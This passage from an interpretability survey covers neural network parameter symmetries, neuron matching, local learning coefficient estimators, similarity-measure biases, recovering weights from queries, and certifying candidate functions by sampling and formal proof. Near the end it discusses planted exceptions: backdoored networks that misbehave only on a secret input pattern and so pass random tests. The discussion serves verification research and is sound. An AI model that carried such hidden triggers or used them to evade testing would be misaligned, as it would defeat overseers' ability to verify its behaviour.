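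The rule must also fix the order of the neurons. Suppose we normalise the absolute-value network and sort by outgoing weight. Both outgoing weights are 1, so errors of 0.001 can decide which neuron comes first, making the canonical incoming weights jump between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Sorting by incoming weight avoids the jump here. With several inputs, every rule must jump somewhere, because we can gradually exchange the weights of two neurons without their weights ever being identical. The orbit returns to where it started, but the neurons have swapped places. Mallik avoids this by choosing representatives only locally, on a "slice" that crosses each nearby orbit once.

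### Matching the neurons of two networks

Another option is to fix one network, A, and choose the point on the orbit of the other network, B, that lies closest to A. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) made this approach popular for reorderings. Its weight-matching method looks for the order of B's neurons that maximises the inner product between the weights of A and B. Reordering doesn't change the length of B's weight vector, so this also minimises the distance between the two weight vectors.

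With one hidden layer, the steps are simple.

1. For each neuron i of A and each neuron j of B, add the inner product of their incoming weights to the inner product of their outgoing weights.
2. Put these scores in a square table.
3. Choose one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible.

Step 3 is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in polynomial time. For the absolute-value network and its swapped copy, each correct pair scores 2 and each wrong pair scores 0.

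In deeper networks, each weight matrix between two hidden layers depends on the order of both layers, and *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes that matching all the layers jointly is NP-hard. *Git Re-Basin* therefore holds all the layers but one fixed, solves the assignment problem for that layer, and repeats this for the layers in random order until nothing changes. The procedure always stops, but it may not find the best solution. A variant compares the neurons' activations on a set of inputs instead of their weights. Weight matching uses no data, which makes it much faster, and *Git Re-Basin* reports that it is surprisingly competitive.

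Matching by reordering alone can fail on relu networks, because the matching scores depend on scale. Suppose A and B both compute relu(x₁) + relu(x₁ + x₂). In both, the second neuron has incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weight 1. The first neuron has incoming weights (10, 0) and outgoing weight 0.1 in A, but incoming weights (0.1, 0) and outgoing weight 10 in B. The correct pairing scores 2 + 3 = 5 and the wrong one scores 10.1 + 10.1 = 20.2, so weight matching pairs the wrong neurons. If we first normalise each neuron's incoming weights and rescale its outgoing weight to compensate, the correct pairing still scores 5, but the wrong one scores only about 4.2.

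Later work builds on the same assignment step. *PLeaS* (2024) permutes the networks and then finds the merged weights by least squares. *Model Merging* (2026) studies matching many models at once. Matching them in pairs can give inconsistent results, because matching A to B and then B to C may not give the same result as matching A to C directly. *DeepWeightFlow* matches a whole collection of networks to one reference before training a model that generates new weights, so the matching puts the networks in a canonical form relative to that reference.

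An assignment algorithm always returns a pairing, even for two unrelated networks. The pairing is informative only if the matched neurons are much more alike than neurons matched the same way between unrelated networks.

### The local learning coefficient

Some invariants describe the shape of the loss around a parameter setting, but curvature is not invariant. For the single neuron with target product 1, the loss ½(aw − 1)² has a largest curvature of a² + w² wherever aw = 1. This is 2 at (a, w) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function.

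The local learning coefficient, λ, is invariant. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) becomes proportional to ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions, λ = d/2. For the single neuron, the low-loss region is a strip around the curve aw = 1 whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½, whereas d/2 would give 1 for its two parameters. The two-neuron absolute-value network has four parameters but two invariant products, so its λ is 1 instead of 2.

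*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proves that λ doesn't change under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the minimum. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, which can't alter the exponent λ. But λ is far from a complete invariant, since a two-neuron network for 2|x| has the same λ as one for |x|.

We can't measure V(ε) directly in a large network. The standard estimator draws random settings w near the minimum w\* and computes

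λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) − L(w\*)),

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss on them, and β is about 1/log n. The probability of drawing w is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − γ‖w − w\*‖²). A method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces these draws by adding noise to small gradient steps, and the term with γ keeps them near w\*.

This formula gives up exact invariance because rescaling changes the distance ‖w − w\*‖. For the single neuron, approximating the loss by its quadratic part gives

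λ̂ ≈ ½ · s / (s + 2γ/(nβ)), with s = a² + w².

When nβ and γ are both 100, the estimate is 0.25 at (1, 1) and 0.49 at (10, 0.1), while the true value is 0.5 at both points. When γ is lowered to 1, both estimates are within 0.005 of the true value. The estimator is nearly invariant only when γ is small enough, but a very small γ lets the draws move away from w\*.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested invariance by rescaling two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant up to statistical error. But they set a separate step size for each layer by hand, using the known scale factor, because otherwise the sampler would have needed extremely small steps. Nobody knows such a factor for two separately trained networks, and Furman and Lau say that the sampler would have to learn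 the step sizes. Changing the step sizes also doesn't change the term with γ, so the experiment doesn't show that the estimator is invariant for every γ. Putting each network in a balanced canonical form before sampling would remove the dependence on scale.

Furman and Lau give strong evidence that their estimates of the local learning coefficient are accurate where they could check them. In deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates agreed with theoretical values of the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest local coefficient among all the best parameter settings. Furman and Lau expected the global and local coefficients to be close. No theoretical values exist for deep nonlinear networks, but in a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, estimates from SGLD agreed with those from a slower sampler that uses the full dataset.

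Several later results concern the sampler:

- *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied γ for a single trained model and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate. It concludes that comparisons need fixed sampler settings. For relu networks this isn't enough, because the same γ confines differently scaled networks to different degrees.
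- *From Global to Local* (2025) found that samplers with adaptive step sizes gave better estimates in deep linear networks.
- *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the bias due to finite step size as an open problem.

Evaluating the loss on small batches adds another error. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, studies an estimator based on the variance of the loss among the draws. Batch losses vary even when the parameters don't, so Cai evaluates each draw on several batches and subtracts this variation. In small networks trained on MNIST, batch variation made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. The corrected estimate dipped and then rose in all five training runs, whereas the raw variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run. During training, the corrected estimate still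 doesn't measure only the learning coefficient. Where the loss has a slope but no curvature, the estimate is proportional to the squared gradient and to the squared radius of the region sampled.

### Comparing activations on a few inputs

If we have activations but no weights, we can estimate similarity measures such as CKA. A small set of inputs biases it upwards. Suppose two layers have p neurons each and respond to N inputs with independent Gaussian noise, so the layers have nothing in common. The expected inner product of their centred Gram matrices, divided by the expected squared size of either matrix, is then

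p / (N + p).

For unrelated layers with 512 neurons, CKA is 0.84 with 100 inputs and 0.05 with 10,000. Most of this false similarity comes from the diagonals of the similarity matrices, since the inner product of any representation with itself is positive. Corrected versions of CKA leave out the diagonal entries and adjust the averages so that the expected inner product of unrelated layers is zero.

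Procrustes distance has the same problem. It is the distance that remains between two sets of hidden vectors after we rotate or reflect one set to bring it as close as possible to the other. Random vectors with 512 coordinates have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04 between them. A rotation can therefore align two unrelated sets of ten such vectors almost exactly. A fairer test is to fit the rotation on one set of inputs and measure the distance on another.

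### Inputs that are too symmetric

More inputs reduce those biases, but they don't help if the inputs preserve a symmetry. Suppose we want to match the inputs of two copies of the absolute-value network, knowing only the distances between hidden vectors within each copy. For the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the representations are (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0). Swapping every input with its negative preserves all the distances, so we can't distinguish 1 from −1, however many more ± pairs we add. If we instead leave out −2, the three remaining distances are 1, √2 and √5, which are all different and so identify every input.

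Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, study this problem for experiments in which researchers align two systems using only their tables of dissimilarities between stimuli, D¹ and D². The alignment is the pairing π of the stimuli that minimises the sum of (D¹ᵢⱼ − D²_π(i)π(j))² over all i and j. If a relabelling of the stimuli leaves D¹ unchanged, applying it before π leaves the sum unchanged. The data therefore determine the pairing only up to such relabellings, whatever the optimiser or the number of measurements.

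Xu and Kanan's main example is a published set of nine equally spaced hues. In a colour model that arranges hues in a circle, rotating the circle preserves every dissimilarity. When they increased the number of optimiser restarts from 5 to 320, the average error on simulated circular data fell only from 0.638 to 0.623. The optimiser recovered nine irregularly placed points at every number of restarts tested. With enough restarts, it also found the right pairing from human judgements of the original nine hues, because those judgements are not perfectly circular.

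For a given set of stimuli, Xu and Kanan compute the smallest penalty for any relabelling that moves at least half of them by more than a quarter of the set's diameter. A penalty of zero means that the set can't identify the pairing under the assumed geometry. They used this criterion to choose nine new colours without looking at any network, then tested them on 93 representations from 12 vision models by aligning one half of each representation's units with the other half. Badly wrong alignments fell from 75% to 2%, and exact ones rose from 8.6% to 52.7%. A non-zero penalty doesn't rule out badly wrong alignments, because a random choice of nine colours still produced them for 15% of the representations.

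Most comparisons of networks avoid this ambiguity because researchers know which input produced each activation, but symmetric inputs can still make the results misleading. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers points on a circle and four relu neurons whose incoming weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 90 degrees apart. A linear readout can recover the input exactly, since relu(t) − relu(−t) = t for each opposite pair of neurons. Rotating all four weight vectors by an angle φ and adjusting the readout therefore preserves the function. But for two inputs at right angles, aligned with the axes, the RSM entry (the inner product of their activations) changes from 0 to 0.5 as φ goes from 0 to 45 degrees. For two opposite inputs on an axis, the entry is 0 for every φ, so testing only that pair would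 miss the change.

### Recovering a network from queries

We can estimate invariants from inputs and outputs alone, and sometimes enough of them to reconstruct the parameters up to symmetry. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording described a way to do this for ReLU networks using the boundaries at which neurons switch on or off.

Within a region where no neuron switches, the network's output is linear, and nearby queries give its slope. A change in slope between two regions indicates a boundary. For |x|, queries at −2 and −1 give a slope of −1, and queries at 1 and 2 give a slope of 1. If there is only one boundary between −1 and 1, it lies where the two lines meet, at x = 0. The change in slope, 2, is the total strength of the neurons there. In a network with several inputs and one hidden layer, crossing a single neuron's boundary changes the gradient by a·w or −a·w, so the queries measure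 this invariant product up to sign.

In deeper networks, first-layer boundaries are flat, but a second-layer boundary bends where it crosses one, because the first-layer neuron starts or stops contributing there. The bends show how the two layers connect. The method can't recover a neuron that never switches, and it needs queries precise enough to locate the boundaries.

*Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) takes a different approach, which also works for smooth activation functions. We call the unknown network the teacher.

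1. Query the teacher and record its numerical outputs. Class labels alone aren't enough.
2. Train several student networks to reproduce those outputs, typically with four times as many hidden neurons as the teacher. The extra neurons make it easier for training to reach a very low error.
3. Group similar neurons from different students. If a student computes the teacher's function exactly, each of its neurons either copies a teacher neuron, up to symmetry, or does nothing useful. Copies recur across students and form clusters, while the other neurons don't.
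4. Replace each cluster with one neuron and fine-tune the result.

The method recovered networks with up to 256 hidden neurons in one layer, trained on MNIST digits, and a network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) then tried 512 neurons with the same 60,000 digit images as queries (*Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*). The students matched the teacher on those images with an error of about 10⁻⁴, but their error on images of clothing was about 5, and the recovered weights were wrong. Counting equations would have suggested that the data were sufficient, because the 60,000 queries returned 600,000 numbers and the teacher had 407,000 parameters.

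The digit images barely varied in some of the directions the neurons detect. Adding noise centred on zero to each pixel didn't fix this, because over 784 pixels it largely cancels in the sum w·x. Beiser and colleagues instead used noise that was positive at every pixel in one copy of an image and negative at every pixel in another. They also built new images from a 3 × 3 grid of patches. The table gives one minus the cosine between each recovered weight vector and the true one, so zero means their directions match exactly.

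| Queries | Number | Average | Worst neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 0.715 | 0.903 |
| Patch grids | 180,000 | 0.005 | 0.577 |
| Patch grids, noise centred on zero | 180,000 | 0.324 | 0.876 |
| Patch grids, one-signed noise | 180,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Digits, one-signed noise | 180,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.0000003 |

Four of these query sets are the same size, but only two recovered every neuron. When Beiser and colleagues started from only 5,000 digits, plain queries worked for up to 32 neurons, one-signed noise for up to 256, and patch grids with one-signed noise for 512. All these teachers had one hidden layer and an activation function chosen to have no sign symmetry, so the results don't carry over directly to ReLU networks or transformers.

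### Building the symmetry into training

We can also choose an architecture that leaves less ambiguity to remove after training. Lutz, Haris and colleagues did this in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) to find out how small transformers classify new points from labelled examples in their input. Each problem had 64 example points, each with seven coordinates and one of three possible classes. The transformers had up to five layers with one attention head each, and no feed-forward layers or normalisation.

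The order of the coordinates and the names of the classes don't matter in this task. These are symmetries of the data, but an ordinary transformer can still use a different arbitrary basis in each layer. Lutz and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the coordinates and class labels before each attention layer and reversed the shuffle afterwards. They used a new shuffle on every pass because the weights could absorb a fixed one.

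If a layer's invariant products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O are unaffected by every such shuffle, each 10 × 10 product has at most six independent numbers. The trained products were close to an even simpler pattern, with one number for the features and one for the labels. Substituting this pattern into the attention formula gives a readable update rule:

1. Each point attends to the examples according to a weighted sum of how similar their features are and how well their labels agree.
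2. The layer adds a multiple of the attention-weighted average of the examples' features to the point's features, and does the same for the labels.

Over several layers, points of the same class gather together, and the point to be classified moves towards one of the groups.

To check that the shuffling hadn't changed the behaviour, Lutz and colleagues compared the new transformers with ordinary ones trained on the same task. The two kinds' predictions, averaged over five training runs, agreed with an R² above 0.98. Their sensitivities to changes in the point being classified had a rank correlation above 0.95, and their sensitivities to individual examples had a rank correlation of about 0.8. The simplified rule matched the ordinary transformers' outputs with an R² of about 0.9.

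Lutz and colleagues conclude that the rule closely matches the computation inside the ordinary transformers. The evidence is indirect, because all these comparisons measure outputs and how they respond to the inputs, and two networks can agree on both while their layers do different things. The evidence is stronger for the shuffled transformers because the rule comes from their own weights.

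## How can observed behaviour certify a candidate function?

A candidate function is an explicit function proposed as a description of what a network computes, such as the update rule that Lutz and colleagues extracted from their transformers. The rule's R² of about 0.9 against the transformers' outputs is an average over the tested inputs. A certificate is a more definite claim with a stated limit on the chance that it is wrong.

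The claim that a candidate function g matches a network f is relative to a distribution P over inputs and a tolerance τ. The functions disagree on an input x if |f(x) − g(x)| > τ. For a classifier, we can compare labels and set τ to zero. The disagreement rate p is the probability that f and g disagree on an input drawn from P.

Testing this claim requires f's outputs but not its weights, so parameter symmetry has no effect on the test.

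### Counting agreements

If we draw n independent inputs from P, the probability of finding no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is below α when p is larger than 1 − α^(1/n). So if we follow the rule "after n agreements in a row, assert that p is at most 1 − α^(1/n)", we make a false assertion with probability at most α. With α = 0.05, it takes 2,995 draws to bring the bound below 0.001.

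| Bound on p | Draws at 95% confidence | Draws at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra draws, but a bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of its inputs. The 95% describes how often the rule works over many uses. It isn't the probability that p is below 0.001 for this particular network, which would also depend on how plausible the candidate was beforehand.

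### Disagreements and early stopping

If we find k disagreements in n draws, we can bound the disagreement rate p with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which k or fewer disagreements would have probability exactly α. One disagreement in 2,995 draws gives a bound of about 0.0016 at 95% confidence. To get below 0.001 with one disagreement, we need 4,742 draws.

We have to choose n before looking at the results. Suppose we plan to pass the candidate if it has no disagreements in 2,995 draws, but when we find exactly one, we continue to 4,742 draws and pass it if there are no more. If p is exactly 0.001, the candidate passes at the first stage with probability 5.0% and at the second with probability 2.6%, or 7.6% in total. Someone who kept drawing and recalculating the bound would eventually get one below the true p, whatever p is.

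A different test lets us stop at any time. We want to refute the claim that p is at least 0.001. Start with a score of 1. After every agreement, multiply it by 0.9998/0.999, and after every disagreement, divide it by 5. If p is exactly 0.001, the expected multiplier is

0.999 × (0.9998/0.999) + 0.001 × (1/5) = 1,

and for larger p it is smaller. So if the claim is true, the score doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then implies that the score ever reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. We can check it after every draw and reject the claim as soon as it gets there.

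Without any disagreements, this takes 3,743 draws, and each disagreement adds about 2,011. If we instead set the score to zero at the first disagreement and change the other multiplier to 1/0.999, we reach 20 after 2,995 agreements, as before. Monitoring an unbroken run of agreements therefore requires no extra draws. The first method needs 748 more because it allows the test to continue after a disagreement.

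### Choosing the candidate with the same data

These calculations assume we fixed g before drawing the inputs. Suppose we instead test a million formulas on the same 2,995 inputs and keep one that never disagrees with the network. If every formula has a disagreement rate of 0.001, we expect about 50,000 of them to pass.

We can correct for this by adding up the chances of error. The probability that at least one formula with p above 0.001 passes n draws is at most 1,000,000 × 0.999ⁿ. This bound falls below 0.05 at about 16,800 draws. Because the required number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of formulas, searching a million formulas takes less than six times as many draws as testing one.

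Testing on fresh data needs even fewer draws. We can use any data and any method to find the candidate, as long as we then test it on 2,995 new draws. The search can even be informal, with a researcher looking at plots and discarding ideas without counting them. But if the candidate fails and the researcher revises it, the next test needs new draws and its own share of the error probability. For example, allowing 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on keeps the total below 5%. The first test then takes 3,688 draws.

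### What a small disagreement rate leaves open

Suppose P is uniform between −10 and 10, and a network computes |x| everywhere except between 7 and 7.002, where its output rises to a million and falls back. Three extra ReLU neurons can produce this spike. An input falls in that interval with probability 0.0001, so 2,995 draws miss the spike 74% of the time. The certificate is then correct, because p is below 0.001. But it limits only how often the functions disagree, so the average error could still be very large.

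The bound also depends on P. If another distribution never makes any set of inputs more than C times as likely as P does, the disagreement rate under it is at most C times p. For example, if users only send inputs between 6 and 8, C is 10, and a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.01. We learn nothing about inputs that P never produces, such as x = 15.

Planted exceptions are the worst case. Someone could build a network that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular 64-bit pattern. An attacker who knows the pattern can include it in every input, but a given 64-bit block of a random input matches it with probability about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so no feasible number of random tests will find it.

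### Checking every input

If the domain is finite and small, we can test every input. The transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023 adds two numbers modulo 113, so it has 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs. Running the network on every pair shows whether it always gives the right answer, without a confidence level or any assumption about P. Sampling saves few tests if we want to rule out even a single wrong answer. If exactly one pair gave a wrong answer, we would have to test 95% of the pairs, or 12,131, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

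Checking a candidate function on every input tests only the outputs we compare. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar network that adds modulo 59 and gets all 3,481 pairs right. The network computes a score for each possible answer c and picks the highest. Earlier work had proposed two formulas for these scores. For each of a few frequencies k, the "clock" formula has a term proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), and the "pizza" formula multiplies that term by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. Both formulas give the highest score to the right answer for every pair, so we can't determine which is the better candidate by checking the answers. When Yip and colleagues compared the formulas with the network's scores, the clock formula had an R² of 0.98 and the pizza formula 0.86.

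### Formal equivalence checking

When there are infinitely many inputs, we can sometimes check them in groups. For the absolute-value network with incoming weights (10, −1) and outgoing weights (0.1, 1), two groups are enough. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron gives 10x and the second gives 0, so the output is x. If x ≤ 0, the output is −x. This proves that the network computes |x| for every real number x.

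For larger relu networks, a solver can do the case analysis. Each relu neuron has two linear cases, active and inactive. The solver searches for an input on which f and g differ by more than τ, and either finds one or proves that none exists. The candidate g must also be piecewise linear, or at least lie between piecewise linear bounds. Unlike sampling, this method requires f's weights, but any weight setting in the fibre works, so non-identifiability doesn't matter here either.

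Verification is difficult because N neurons have up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive states. Solvers can discard many combinations at once, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of relu networks is NP-complete. A proof about real numbers must also allow for rounding when the network runs on a computer. For instance, 0.1 has no exact binary representation, so a computer running the rescaled network computes |x| only approximately.

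### Shorter proofs from a network's structure

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs by using knowledge of how the network works. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The candidate is the maximum function. A proof that the accuracy is at least b on uniformly random inputs also proves that the disagreement rate is at most 1 − b.

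Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program, given any weights for this architecture, returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on one network's weights. The program's running time is therefore a good measure of the proof's length.

The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend much more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the numbers they attend to. They then used this structure in two ways:

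- Attention takes a weighted average, so the program doesn't need to test every combination of numbers. A network is right on a sequence if it is right on all the simpler sequences that have the same maximum and last number and at most one other number from the original. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.
- The 64 × 64 table of attention scores has almost the same pattern in every row. The program can replace it with a simple approximation and assume the worst about whatever the approximation leaves out.

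| Proof | Accuracy proved (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Test only the simpler sequences | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Also avoid every step that takes cubic time | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also approximate the attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | 28.4% | 2²² |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The later proofs give much weaker bounds. The networks are the same in every row, so the bounds weaken entirely because of the worst-case assumptions. When Gross and colleagues approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that larger networks may often have no short explanation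 of why such errors don't accumulate.

Random sampling estimates accuracy better than the short proofs do. Two disagreements in 2,995 draws would give an upper bound of 0.21% on the disagreement rate, whereas the second proof allows a rate of up to 4.69%. The proofs add certainty, and the second also identifies particular inputs on which the network must be right.

### Proofs that depend on the explanation

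In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings, and therefore 14,400 input pairs.

The program takes the weights and a proposed explanation, and uses the explanation to build an idealised network. For each input pair, it calculates the margin by which the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its other scores, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. The bound has to be valid even when the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only weaken it.

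Under Wu and colleagues' own explanation, the idealised network is so symmetric that one forward pass checks its answers on all pairs. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks but gave no guarantee for roughly half. An earlier explanation gave no guarantee for any network.

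The exhaustive check showed that all 100 networks were perfectly accurate, so a failed proof is not evidence against the candidate function. It does suggest that the explanation is incomplete, and Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a useful bound departed from the explanation in specific ways. They also caution that a poor bound may only mean that someone translated a good explanation badly into a proof.

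Feed-forward layers are harder. Yip and colleagues showed that the one in their modular-addition network approximates an integral,

∫ relu(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the approximation, with a width that depends on its weights. To bound the error, they removed the linear part of relu, which they could handle separately. The slope of the remaining curve is never steeper than 2, so each rectangle's width and position limit its error, whatever a, b and c are. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't run through the input pairs. It bounds the relative error at between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is between 3% and 5%. This is better than no information, but it is far too loose to prove that the network adds correctly.

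*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle extend the method to networks described by a crosscoder, a learned dictionary of features that spans several layers. The proof would assign each feed-forward neuron its dominant feature and count every other feature's influence on that neuron as error. A neuron that responds to many features would therefore weaken the bound.

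### Finite tests for a known class of functions

A few queries can prove that f equals a candidate function everywhere if we know enough about f in advance. Suppose f is a ReLU network of any depth with one input and no biases. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so f(1) and f(−1) determine the whole function. If both are 1, then f(x) = |x| for every x.

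With biases, no finite set of inputs is enough to certify every candidate function. This is true even for the one-parameter family relu(x − t), because every function with t larger than all the test inputs outputs zero on all of them. A smooth activation function doesn't necessarily help, since it can also be exactly zero on one side of a point.

Analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point, behave differently. If an analytic function on a connected domain is zero on a whole region, it is zero everywhere. Tanh networks are analytic in both their inputs and their parameters, but relu networks are not.

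In *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*, Sontag proved that for an analytic family with r parameters, almost every choice of 2r + 1 experiments has the following property: any two parameter settings that compute different functions give different results in at least one of the experiments. The same experiments work for all pairs of settings. The work was motivated by cell biology, but for a network each experiment can be a query. Parameter symmetries are no obstacle, because settings that compute the same function don't have to be told apart.

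The proof counts dimensions. Let the inputs have m coordinates and suppose we make q queries.

1. A pair of parameter settings has 2r coordinates.
2. If the two settings compute different functions, the inputs on which they agree are the zeros of a non-zero analytic function. These zeros have dimension at most m − 1.
3. For a given pair, the lists of q queries that all fail to distinguish the two settings therefore have dimension at most q(m − 1).
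4. Over all pairs, the failing lists have dimension at most 2r + q(m − 1), or qm + 2r − q. All possible lists have dimension qm. If q = 2r + 1, the failing lists have at least one dimension too few, so they have measure zero.

For every r, Sontag also constructs a family in which no list of 2r queries works, so the theorem can't be improved in general. But r + 1 queries are enough to test one fixed candidate, because only f's parameters can then vary and step 1 gives r coordinates instead of 2r. For example, a tanh network with one input, three hidden neurons and one output has ten parameters. If f and g both have this architecture, exactly equal answers to 11 generic queries prove that f = g, which rules out even a planted exception.

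The theorem assumes exact measurements. It guarantees that different functions give different answers, but not that the answers differ by any particular amount, and Sontag leaves the effect of noise open. That effect can be serious even in a family with one parameter, such as tanh(x − t + 1) − tanh(x − t − 1), which is a bump of height 1.5 centred at t. For queries between −1 and 1, the bumps with t = 20 and t = 30 both give answers below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. In exact arithmetic these answers differ, but with measurement noise of 0.01 we would need about 10²⁸ repetitions at x = 0 to see the difference, even though the functions differ by about 1.5 at x = 20.

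For ReLU networks, *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc) gives conditions that we can check on any finite list of inputs. As long as changing the parameters doesn't switch any neuron on or off at these inputs, the outputs are a linear function of the path products. Calculating the ranks of certain matrices can then show that any nearby parameter setting with the same outputs on the list differs only by positive rescaling. For the two-neuron absolute-value network without biases, the inputs 1 and −1 are enough, but 1 and 2 are not. The result is local, so it can certify a candidate only if we already know that the candidate's weights are close to the network's, up to rescaling.

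### From the function back to the inside

If we have proved that f and g are exactly equal, we may be able to learn something about f's weights without looking at them. We need an identifiability theorem for an architecture that contains f, and a way to write g as a network of the same architecture. By the theorem, both networks' weights then lie on the same orbit, so every invariant we calculate from g's weights has the same value for f's.

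For example, if we know that f has two relu neurons and no biases, then f(1) = f(−1) = 1 proves that f computes |x|. The fibre of |x| is a single orbit in this architecture, so each neuron of f satisfies a|w| = 1, as in g = relu(x) + relu(−x).

We can often check the theorem's conditions on g alone. If f and g are tanh networks with one hidden layer and the same number of neurons, it is enough that g is irreducible. By Sussmann's theorem, f's weights are then the same as g's, up to reordering and sign flips.

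### When the functions are only close

Sampling never proves exact equality, and approximate equality may not be enough for this step, depending on the architecture. It is enough in the two-neuron network without biases, because the product a|w| for the positive neuron equals f(1), so an error of τ in the output causes an error of at most τ in the product.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues distinguish identifiability from inverse stability, a stronger property which guarantees that two networks with similar outputs also have similar parameters, up to symmetry. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?* (Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs, 2019) shows that ReLU networks don't have this property in general.

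Functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. For example, a spike of height 0.01 added to |x| can have sides with a slope of 100 or more if it is narrow enough. The outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but producing the spike takes large weights that |x| alone doesn't require.

Even when the slopes are close, the weights may not be. Consider two functions of two inputs:

f(x) = relu(x₁) + relu(x₁) and g(x) = 2 relu(x₁) + 0.001 relu(x₂).

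If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the outputs of f and g differ by at most 0.001, and so do their slopes. Someone who accepted g as a description of f and used it to identify f's neurons would wrongly conclude that one of them responds to x₂, when both respond only to x₁. Reducing the coefficient below 0.001 brings the functions closer together but doesn't correct this error.

Berner and colleagues also prove that inverse stability holds for networks with one hidden layer on a restricted set of parameter settings, if we measure the distance between functions by their slopes as well as their values. The restriction excludes redundant neurons such as the two in f. To use the result, we would have to bound the difference in slopes over the whole domain and know that f belongs to the restricted set, and we can't do either by counting agreements on random inputs.

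### Can finite data ever establish equivalence?

Glukhov (2026), in *Position: Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, argues that behavioural tests can show that two trained systems differ but can never show that they are the same. Two systems may agree on a dataset of any size and differ on the next input. Glukhov uses the universal approximation theorem, by which large enough networks can approximate any continuous function, to argue that such pairs always exist. He concludes that finite data leave a system's function undetermined, which he considers a worse problem than the function being hard to verify. He worries most about regulated and high-security uses, where someone could modify a system so that it passes every test and misbehaves on one chosen input.

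Finite data cannot show that two systems agree on every input if we know nothing about them except their answers. Tests can miss a disagreement confined to a few inputs, such as the spike between 7 and 7.002. A sampling certificate makes a smaller claim, that the disagreement rate under P is below a stated bound, and finite data can support that claim with a known probability of error. The certificate allows for the systems to disagree on some untested inputs.

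The appeal to universal approximation also assumes that the network can be as large as necessary. With a fixed architecture, the objection depends on which one it is. Two exact outputs are enough to determine the function of a relu network with one input and no biases, and exact outputs at r + 1 generic inputs are enough for an analytic family with r parameters. If the domain is small and finite, we can test every input. If we have the weights, a formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. A proof of equivalence needs only one setting of the weights that computes the function, so Glukhov's argument that weights can't identify a system because many settings compute the same function doesn't rule it out.

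Glukhov asks researchers who claim that two models are equivalent to specify the region of inputs and the tolerance. In a sampling certificate, P and τ specify these. His concern about deliberate tampering remains, because no practical number of tests rules out a planted exception in a large network that we can only query, with noisy or rounded answers.

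## Which claims about the inside need more than behaviour?

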